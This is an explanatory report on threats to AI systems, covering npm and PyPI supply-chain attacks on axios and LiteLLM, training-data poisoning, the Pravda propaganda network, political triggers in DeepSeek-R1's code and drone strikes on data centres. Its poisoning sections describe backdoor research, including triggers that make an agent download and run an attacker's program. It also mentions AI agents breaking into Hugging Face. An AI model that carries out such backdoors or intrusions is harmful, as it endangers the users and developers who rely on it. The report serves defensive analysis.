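An AI product may depend on hundreds of free libraries written by other programmers, each with a maintainer, often a volunteer. The maintainer keeps the source code in a repository, usually on GitHub, and publishes finished versions, called packages, on a registry. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, and Python programmers use PyPI. A program lists the packages it needs, and installing the program automatically fetches them, along with any other packages they depend on.

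When a programmer saves a change, an automated build system can download the required packages, then test, sign and publish the program, often without anyone watching. The system needs passwords and access keys to do this, so it is an attractive target for attackers who want to steal them.

AI developers also download finished models from sharing sites such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Many also install connectors, small programs that let a model search a company's files or send an email. Connectors often use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and each usually holds a key to the service it connects to. Someone who tampers with a connector could steal the key or change what the model reads from that service.

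A thief who takes over a maintainer's account can publish malware under a name that thousands of developers already trust. How far it spreads depends on the library's popularity, how long the bad version stays up and how many users accept new versions automatically. The October attack on LiteLLM allows a rough calculation. The security firm Socket put LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), and the bad version was on PyPI for 104 minutes. A week has 10,080 minutes, so at the average rate PyPI would have served

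23,000,000 × 104 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 237,000 downloads

in that time. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the bad version, as Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports. That is about a fifth of the total, and most of the other downloads were presumably of older versions that users had specifically asked for. The number of victims is smaller than the number of downloads, because one build system may fetch the same package many times a day.

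Some model files can run code too. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, has long saved weights using pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading a model can therefore run a program hidden by whoever made the file. The model may work perfectly afterwards, giving the user no reason to suspect anything.

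### Three attacks in 2026

| | axios, March | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | A fake company tricked the lead maintainer | Probably credentials stolen through a security scanner | A key exposed in May and never cancelled |
| Time on the registry | Just under 3 hours | 40 minutes or 3 hours (accounts differ) | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads of the bad version | Unknown | Unknown | About 49,000 |
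| What was taken | No confirmed theft at OpenAI | Passwords and access keys | Passwords and access keys; the thief soon tried some of them |
| Who is blamed | UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea | TeamPCP, a criminal group | Nobody so far |
| Was AI the target? | No sign of it | Probably not | Probably, for access to models |

### The fake meeting behind the axios attack

The axios library lets JavaScript programs exchange data over the web. The attack began about two weeks before the malware appeared, when somebody posing as the founder of a real company contacted the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces Saayman's account of what followed. The impostor invited him to a chat workspace with the company's branding, which contained what he now presumes were fake profiles of its staff and of other maintainers. He then joined a Microsoft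 Teams meeting that several people seemed to be attending. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attacker control of his computer and his npm account.

The attacker published a new version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and about 40 minutes later published another in an older series that many programs still use. Both versions required a second package, which the attacker had created to carry the malware. Installing either version automatically ran this package's set-up script, which fetched a backdoor suited to the computer's operating system and then tried to erase its own traces. The backdoor could list files, run commands and install further programs, according to Google's analysis of the attack, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues,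 2026).

Other developers noticed around 01:00 and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete the warnings. According to Datadog Security Labs, a second maintainer tried to lock the attacker out but could not, because Saayman's account had higher permissions. The second maintainer contacted npm, which removed the bad versions at 03:15.

Nobody has published a count of the computers that installed the compromised versions. Larsen and colleagues put normal downloads at over 100 million a week for the main series and 83 million for the older one, while Datadog Security Labs gives just over 3 million in total. A difference in timing can't explain so large a gap. Datadog also found bugs in the Windows and Linux versions of the backdoor. The Linux version crashed inside containers, the sealed-off environments in which many build systems run,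 so the malware probably worked on fewer company systems than the download figures suggest.

### What happened at OpenAI

The automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps was one of the systems that ran the compromised version of Axios, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). That process had access to a certificate that Macs use to verify that ChatGPT, the programming assistant Codex and the web browser Atlas come from OpenAI. A thief with the certificate could have signed a fake ChatGPT app to look genuine.

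OpenAI concluded that the malware "likely" did not take the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate reached the process. The company hired an outside forensics firm and found no sign that anyone had misused the certificate, reached user data or altered its software. It replaced the certificate anyway and stopped supporting older versions of its Mac apps on 8 May. Outsiders can't check whether the certificate was stolen, but the answer matters less now because Macs will block new downloads signed with it.

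OpenAI traced the problem to its own settings. The process used a "floating tag", a label that somebody can later move to a different version, when it should have named one exact version. It also accepted new packages as soon as they appeared. Waiting a day would have protected OpenAI, since the bad versions of axios were available for less than three hours.

### Why Google blames North Korea

Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, which it describes as a financially motivated group linked to North Korea and active since at least 2018. The main evidence is the backdoor, an upgraded version of one that Google had already attributed to UNC1069. Both versions contact their server in the same pattern, identify themselves with the same unusual browser name and store further programs in the same folders. Larsen and colleagues also found that somebody had connected to the attacker's server through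 a VPN address that UNC1069 had used before. (A VPN hides a user's real internet address.) The server was on the same hosting network as servers the group had used in past operations.

The backdoor is good evidence of UNC1069's involvement if no other group has its code. It would then be more informative than SugarGh0st, the malware sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024, which anybody could have built from public code. The VPN address is weaker evidence because many customers may share it. Saayman thought the approach matched Google's earlier description of UNC1069's methods, but another group could have read that description and copied the methods.

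Larsen and colleagues give no level of confidence and do not say who in North Korea controls the group. The financial motive doesn't rule out an official operation, because North Korea's government is widely accused of using hackers to steal money for the state. In other countries, the same motive would suggest ordinary criminals. OpenAI does not name a state in its report. News coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) makes the link to North Korea by adding Google's attribution to OpenAI's account.

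The attackers chose a library that web developers everywhere use, and OpenAI happened to be one of its users. None of this suggests that they were looking for AI companies, though they might still have recognised the value of OpenAI's certificate if they had obtained it.

### The security scanner that led to LiteLLM

A single installation of LiteLLM may hold keys to every AI provider that a company uses. In March 2026, LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack on LiteLLM to 19 March, when attackers tampered with Trivy. LiteLLM believes the tampering gave them the credentials to publish under its name.

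On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. One of them ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. A coding error made it start copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory, which led a developer called McMahon to find it. Without that error, it might have stayed hidden for longer.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were exposed for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI blocked them. NHS Digital (2026), which warns English health organisations about cyber threats, reported in an alert that PyPI blocked them at 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package before 16:00. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) says LiteLLM's team had worked with PyPI to delete both versions by then. The cautious advice makes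 sense, and the 40-minute figure may understate the exposure.

The malware looked for passwords and keys to cloud services, databases and other systems. Some victims had not chosen to install LiteLLM themselves. It came with another program, such as a toolkit for building AI agents or an MCP connector. SOCRadar, a security vendor, says the thieves also collected keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that sellers were offering the data on the messaging app Telegram.

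The total damage is hard to measure. The security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. Help Net Security describes the archive as the product of the LiteLLM attack, but SOCRadar says the thieves had been collecting data for five days before they reached LiteLLM, so much of the archive may have come through Trivy. A company's domain can also appear in stolen data even if no one entered its network.

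### Who was TeamPCP?

The technical evidence supports TeamPCP's claim of responsibility. Snyk found that the malicious version of Trivy carried the same password-stealing program as later parts of the campaign and sent data to the same infrastructure. The attackers also used stolen credentials in the same way at each stage, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026).

On 26 August Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, and alleged they were members of TeamPCP. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that police called them "principal participants" and said the group paid them in cryptocurrency. Police estimate that the wider campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and took more than 500,000 credentials. These allegations still have to be proved in court.

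Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, doesn't think TeamPCP was a state actor. He also hesitates to call it organised crime, and thinks its members are not especially sophisticated but quick to use other people's ideas, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). If he is right, an attack can have international effects without a government behind it.

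The March campaign also seems to have hit LiteLLM more or less by accident. Trend Micro says the campaign did not specifically target AI systems and reached LiteLLM as it spread through developers' tools. In May, a similar attack affected the Python package of Mistral AI, a French model developer, but according to LiteLLM it also hit more than 170 packages on npm.

### The October attack was more clearly about AI

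On 21 October LiteLLM's release system published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that in May the company had accidentally put a file containing a master key in a public repository. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. On 10 October somebody used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents. The intruder found an access token there that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account and gave them control of all the company's code.

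The intruder then stole tokens from two engineers and tried to change the release process under their names. When the changes were not approved, the intruder used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and made the process fetch its code from a lookalike repository.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to one device in its office, to approve releases. But earlier that week it had relaxed this rule to deliver fixes faster, letting any two engineers approve a release. The intruder used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang admit that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the rule anyway, though less quietly.

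The malware searched for the login files of AI programming assistants, including Codex and Claude. Within LiteLLM's own systems, the intruder had mainly sought keys to AI models. About four and a half hours after publishing the malware, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which models they gave access to. Wiz thinks this fits "LLMjacking", in which criminals use AI services through other people's accounts and leave the owners with the bill. Such stolen access could also supply the transfer stations that resell American models, but nobody has shown that it did.

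All this suggests that the attacker wanted at least to use or sell AI, but not that they tried to steal a model's weights or change how a model behaves. LiteLLM has not named the attacker, and there is no public evidence that a state was involved.

The company's first explanation of the break-in was wrong or at least incomplete. News reports, including IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, had said the company suspected that the intruder got in through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in log files. Two days later Jensen and Wang replaced that account with the one about the uncancelled key. Early attributions of attacks deserve similar caution, including the one Google published on the day of the axios attack.

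### North Korean recruiters and job applicants

The use of a fake company to deceive Saayman resembles a trick that North Korean hackers have played on programmers for years. They pose as recruiters, arrange an interview and ask the candidate to complete a coding exercise that contains malware. They have mostly wanted cryptocurrency. An engineer at an AI company would be just as easy to approach, and might have keys to unpublished code or models on the laptop used for the exercise.

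North Korea also has IT workers who apply for remote jobs abroad under false or borrowed identities. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. She kept the employers' laptops in her home, so the workers appeared to be in the United States. The following month, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get jobs at large American technology companies and then to do the work.

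These workers mainly earn wages for the North Korean government. But a North Korean engineer hired by an AI developer under a false name could have the same easy access to documents that Linwei Ding had at Google, which could be worth much more than the salary. Neither Chapman's case nor Anthropic's report involved the theft of a model.

The axios attack and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's tampering with Claude Code show that groups linked to North Korea are willing to tamper with software that AI developers make or use. They are much weaker evidence that North Korea wants to sabotage AI or copy its rivals' models.

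### What the protections stop

A digital signature shows that a package came from a particular person or build system and that nobody has changed it since. Checking for one could have exposed the axios attack. Endor Labs found that every legitimate release in the main axios series came through GitHub's automated system, with cryptographic proof of its origin. The attacker uploaded the bad version by hand, without that proof or matching source code on GitHub. npm accepted the upload, but a developer who required the proof would have rejected it.

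A signature does not protect users when the attacker controls the system that signs. LiteLLM added signatures and limited who could publish after the March attack, yet it admits that in October its own system "built, signed and published" the malware. In November it stopped keeping a permanent signing key, so there is no longer one to steal. That change alone would not have prevented the October attack, because the intruder could let LiteLLM's system do the signing. Comparing the package with the official source code would have worked better, since the malware was not in the public code.

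Pinning means telling a program to install one exact version of a package. It protected users of LiteLLM's official ready-made installation in March. But developers can pin a version by its label, which attackers may be able to move to different code. When attackers took over Trivy, they redirected 75 of the 76 labels on one of its components to malicious code, so developers who thought they had chosen an old version got malware. Pinning by a fingerprint computed from the code avoids this, because any change to the code changes the fingerprint.

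A pinned program also misses new security fixes until somebody updates it. A waiting period is a compromise. Waiting one day would have been long enough to avoid all three attacks in the table, but the approach relies on other people finding the malware in the meantime, and it delays urgent fixes too. OpenAI says it sped up the introduction of waiting periods and other controls after the axios attack. It still had to replace its signing certificates again after an attack on TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

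The usual alternative to pickle for model files is safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed. It stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, so loading the file doesn't run any code. Recent versions of PyTorch also block most code in pickle files by default. Neither measure protects a user who agrees to run separate program files that come with a model. A file format also can't show whether someone has trained the model to behave badly, for example by poisoning its training data.

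## Can a state plant false or harmful material in training data?

Researchers have planted backdoors in experimental models by adding a few hundred documents to the training data, but there is no public case of a state doing this to a model in general use. State propaganda does reach training data in large amounts and seems to make some models' answers more favourable to governments, although governments probably wrote most of it for human readers.

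Suppose Arvania, the invented country from earlier, claims an island that belongs to its neighbour. Its intelligence agency could plant a backdoor by publishing pages that teach a model to do something harmful whenever a certain phrase appears. Its state media could publish thousands of articles calling the island Arvanian, hoping that models learn the claim. Or a ministry could publish a single page about the island and wait for a chatbot to find it while searching the web.

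| | Backdoor | Mass propaganda | Pages found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the effect is stored | In the weights | In the weights | Nowhere; the chatbot reads the page again for each answer |
| When it starts | With the next model | With the next model | As soon as a search engine lists the page |
| Who is affected | Users whose requests contain the trigger | Anyone who asks about the subject | Anyone whose question leads to the page |
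| How a developer can remove it | Further training may not be enough | Further training, or better data | Block the site |

Evidence for one of these methods is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a chatbot that cites a propaganda site probably found it by searching, and may have learned nothing from it in training. A state that can give orders to a developer or tamper with a finished model file does not need any of these methods.

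### Getting a page into the training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of planting material in training data. Several popular image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded the images separately. When a site's domain name expired, anyone could buy it and put different images there. The researchers calculated that spending $60 on domains would have given a buyer control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors in models by poisoning that small a share of the training data.

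The team also found a weakness in Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of all its articles. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker could predict when an article would be copied and change it just beforehand. The false version would then stay in the copy that developers download. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets it had studied added checks for altered files. The team knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

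The $60 price applied only to image datasets in 2023. Language models learn mostly from ordinary web pages, and developers discard many of the pages they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attacker could get a comment from a randomly chosen page into training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

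About 3.4% of pages have comment sections, 71.9% of planted comments survive the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting texts pass the filters for language and quality. An attacker who wanted 250 comments in the training data would have to try nearly 190,000 pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have comment sections, so a program could easily post to them all.

Graf and colleagues simulated the attack on saved pages, using one open project's filters. Real sites may block automated comments, and commercial developers may filter more strictly. But a government with its own websites could publish the material there instead of in comment sections.

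### Why 250 documents were enough

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each one's data.

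Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until it saw the trigger, then produce gibberish. The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between at each step. They counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were too few to succeed.

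The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The larger models were trained on far more clean text but were no harder to poison, perhaps because they learn more from each example.

Two further tests gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team poisoned the data used to fine-tune finished models, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

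The 250-document result has important limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-R1. Gibberish is also more annoying than dangerous, and the team chose it because it is easy to measure in an unfinished model. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and the German backdoor slowly weakened as clean training continued. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims, which read like normal text.

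### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team that included several Anthropic researchers, tested a much more harmful backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was designed to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address when it encountered the trigger. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so the same backdoor could serve many purposes.

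One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any folder name containing "anthropic". Anthropic's computers could already have folders with such names, so the attacker would not have to plant anything there.

Poisoned transcripts that showed an agent obeying the trigger had little effect after the clean training. Ordinary-looking prose that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update, worked much better and is also harder to filter out. The table shows the results when this prose made up 0.1% of the training data, after all the clean training.

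| Weights in the model | Folder name containing "anthropic" | Unusual punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are less alarming than they look, because the team ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the command even once. If every attempt had the same chance, a 92.7% rate would mean about 8% per attempt. That would still be dangerous in an agent that handles thousands of tasks.

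The number of documents is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. In the one training run with 2,500 documents, the punctuation trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests. The team did not try the more effective folder-name trigger with so few documents. The 250-document result therefore can't simply be applied to harmful backdoors, although a state could probably publish half a million documents.

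Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because their attack succeeded more often on larger models in their tests. But their largest model was smaller than the 13-billion-weight model from 2025, and they could not afford to train anything close to a commercial model. Their backdoor also produced only one fixed command. They did not test whether an attacker could train a model to put a different subtle flaw in each program it writes, which would be harder to detect.

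### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to feed propaganda to AI models is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper. The sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. They mostly copy from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one site in the network had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

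The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the network was writing for machines, a practice it called "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the project's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers only to a "potential intent". The operators might instead want to raise their search rankings or be paid for each article.

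Descriptions of the network's link to the state vary too. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) calls the network "pro-Kremlin", which describes its politics. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls it "Kremlin-backed", which would put it at "supported" on the scale of state involvement used earlier.

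Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Seven months later, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found little evidence of grooming. Only 5% of the answers the researchers collected repeated disinformation, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

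| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Subjects | 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread | 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims |
| Wording | Two-thirds of prompts invited the falsehood or assumed it, according to critics | Included plain questions such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social |
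| Scoring | Counted warnings that a claim was unverified as disinformation, according to critics | Counted repeated claims separately from references to Kremlin-linked sites |
| False claim repeated | 33% | 5% |
| Suspect sites cited | By seven of the ten chatbots | In 8% of answers |

The criticisms in the table come from Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion article, which also complains that NewsGuard refused to share its prompts. If the critics are right about the wording, both results could be accurate. Suppose chatbots repeat a false claim in 5% of answers to plain questions and 47% of answers to leading ones. An audit with one plain question for every two leading ones would then report

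(5 + 47 + 47) ÷ 3 = 33%

The 47% figure is invented to make the arithmetic work, but it shows how much the choice of prompts can affect the result. Leading questions are a fair test of how a chatbot treats someone who already believes a rumour, but they don't reliably show how often ordinary users get propaganda.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable material. If only propaganda sites mention an obscure rumour, a chatbot that searches for it will find only propaganda. Manipulation is still possible, because a network that publishes millions of articles could fill such gaps on purpose. Thirteen prompts are also too few to show how common the problem is across subjects and languages.

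Neither audit shows that the Pravda network has changed any model's weights. NewsGuard's strongest evidence is that seven chatbots directly cited Pravda articles, as the news site Nukta reports, which suggests that they found the articles through web search. Sadeghi and Blachez also refer to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy nevertheless presents NewsGuard's audit as evidence about training data. To check whether the answers come from training data or web search, a tester could turn off web search and ask the same questions again.

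The university's writer repeated two of NewsGuard's prompts in November 2025. ChatGPT and Copilot called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers, but two prompts are too few to show much, and the companies may have corrected those answers after the publicity. The network may also reach models indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited its sites, and most developers train on Wikipedia. Some developers now try to remove this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes filtering Russian state propaganda from the training data.

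### What state media does to a model's answers

There is better evidence that ordinary state media affect models through training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2026) compared Chinese state media with CulturaX, an open dataset of web text. At least 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of them in the dataset.

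To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model further on it, then gave the model standard training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted articles answered no.

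Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models gave more favourable accounts of governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. These comparisons can't rule out other causes, since people writing in Chinese may view China more favourably. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been unintentional, but that governments now have a reason to seek it.

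An experiment by Graf and colleagues suggests that planting an opinion could be harder than planting a backdoor. They added short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to 0.1% of the training data. A model with 1.3 billion weights then preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The larger models generally lost more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors worked better in larger models. Fine-tuning may weaken a planted opinion more than a backdoor because it covers similar questions and answers but never includes the backdoor's secret trigger. This may also be why the Llama model stayed favourable to China in Chinese, since its later training was in English.

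The amount of state media varies greatly between languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched another large collection of web text. They found that state media of all kinds, including independent public broadcasters, fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Within that state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%, and much of the recent rise came from independent public broadcasters blocking crawlers. Government-controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of all pages, more than half of them from government-controlled outlets.

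Li and colleagues also tested models that read state media while answering. When a model was given articles from one country in a territorial dispute, its answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. Arvania's ministry might therefore influence a model's answers more with one well-placed English page about the island than with thousands of articles that the model may never train on.

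### Did politics make DeepSeek's code worse?

Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could undermine national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* treats the restrictions in Chinese models as censorship that the state requires and companies carry out. This state influence is public policy and involves no secret trigger.

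In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of tests with no political context. That rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to less secure code. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

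CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases on 50 programming tasks, five times each, so each combination produced 250 answers. The Tibet result means 68 flawed programs instead of about 48. With so many combinations, a few would stand out by chance. CrowdStrike says several differences were statistically significant, but it gives few of the individual rates. It doesn't give the rate for the combination that described the user as Islamic State, which would have helped show whether R1 writes worse code for any controversial group. Another AI model scored the programs and agreed with a human about 91% of the time.

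The evidence for deliberate sabotage is poor. The increase in insecure code was small and unreliable for a weapon, and in one example the code was invalid, which would make it useless to an attacker. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. Researchers have seen similar side effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment.

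R1's training data could also be the cause. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, its choice of languages and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Llama did not share R1's original training data, so it may have picked up the behaviour from those answers. If so, a company that distils a Chinese model could copy its political biases without noticing.

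DeepSeek could test the political explanation by retraining the model without the political material. Outsiders can download R1's weights and repeat CrowdStrike's tests, but they can't see the training data or the instructions DeepSeek's staff received.

### How would anyone know?

Ordinary testing would probably miss a well-made backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and they almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger. A tester would have to guess the trigger, and few people outside Anthropic would think to try the company's folder names. So the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no state has tried this.

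To show that a state was responsible, investigators would first have to find the trigger and the training documents that made the model respond to it. For most commercial models, only the developer can search the training data. The developer could then train smaller models with and without those documents to check whether they caused the behaviour. Finally, investigators would have to connect the documents with a government. A page on a state-owned site would not be enough if its author had copied it from elsewhere.

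A backdoor like the one in the 2026 experiment would be easier to trace once somebody used it, because the infected computer has to contact the attacker's web address. Investigators could examine the server there, as Google did after the axios attack. A backdoor that only made a model write slightly weaker code would give them no server to examine.

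## Have states attacked data centres and chip makers?

Iran has hit commercial data centres in the Gulf with drones, putting computers out of action. Hackers whom researchers link to China have tried to break into companies in Taiwan's chip industry, most likely to get information. AI does not seem to have been the main reason for the drone strikes or the hacking, but Iran has also threatened to destroy a large AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi.

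### Drones against Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, said that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to 404 Media. The next day AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its UAE sites and that a strike near a site in Bahrain had damaged it, according to a notice quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

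| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of March | UAE, two sites | Direct drone hits, fires, loss of power | AWS |
| Start of March | Bahrain, one site | Damage from a drone strike nearby | AWS |
| April | Bahrain, a second group of data centres | Disruption that took the whole Bahrain operation offline | AWS |
| 21 July | Bahrain | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's site | Iran only |

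Banking apps, payment services and company software stopped working in the region. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, found that more than six months later over 130 AWS services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored only five at each site. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS admitted it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three parts of its UAE operation. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. AWS gave no date for reopening and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

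The July claim came from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the part of Iran's armed forces that controls most of its missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, says that nobody had independently verified the claim and that Amazon had not commented. Even if it is true, the strike may have made little difference to customers, because Amazon's Bahrain operation had been offline since April.

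These attacks are much easier to attribute than most hacking. News agencies attributed the drones to Iran, and Mehr News, an Iranian agency, describes the strikes in *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* as the first deliberate attack on a data centre in a military conflict. On the scale of state involvement used earlier, the attacks belong at the first step, "run by a state service".

In March, Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* reported that it was still unclear whether Iran had meant to hit Amazon. The drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else. But two Amazon sites in the UAE took direct hits within about two days, which would be unlikely if nobody had aimed at them.

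### Why spare sites did not save Bahrain

AWS groups its data centres into regions, such as Bahrain or the UAE. Each region has at least three separate availability zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other, and each zone has one or more data centres. *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame. He says losing one data centre hardly matters because others take over its work, but losing several may leave too little capacity.

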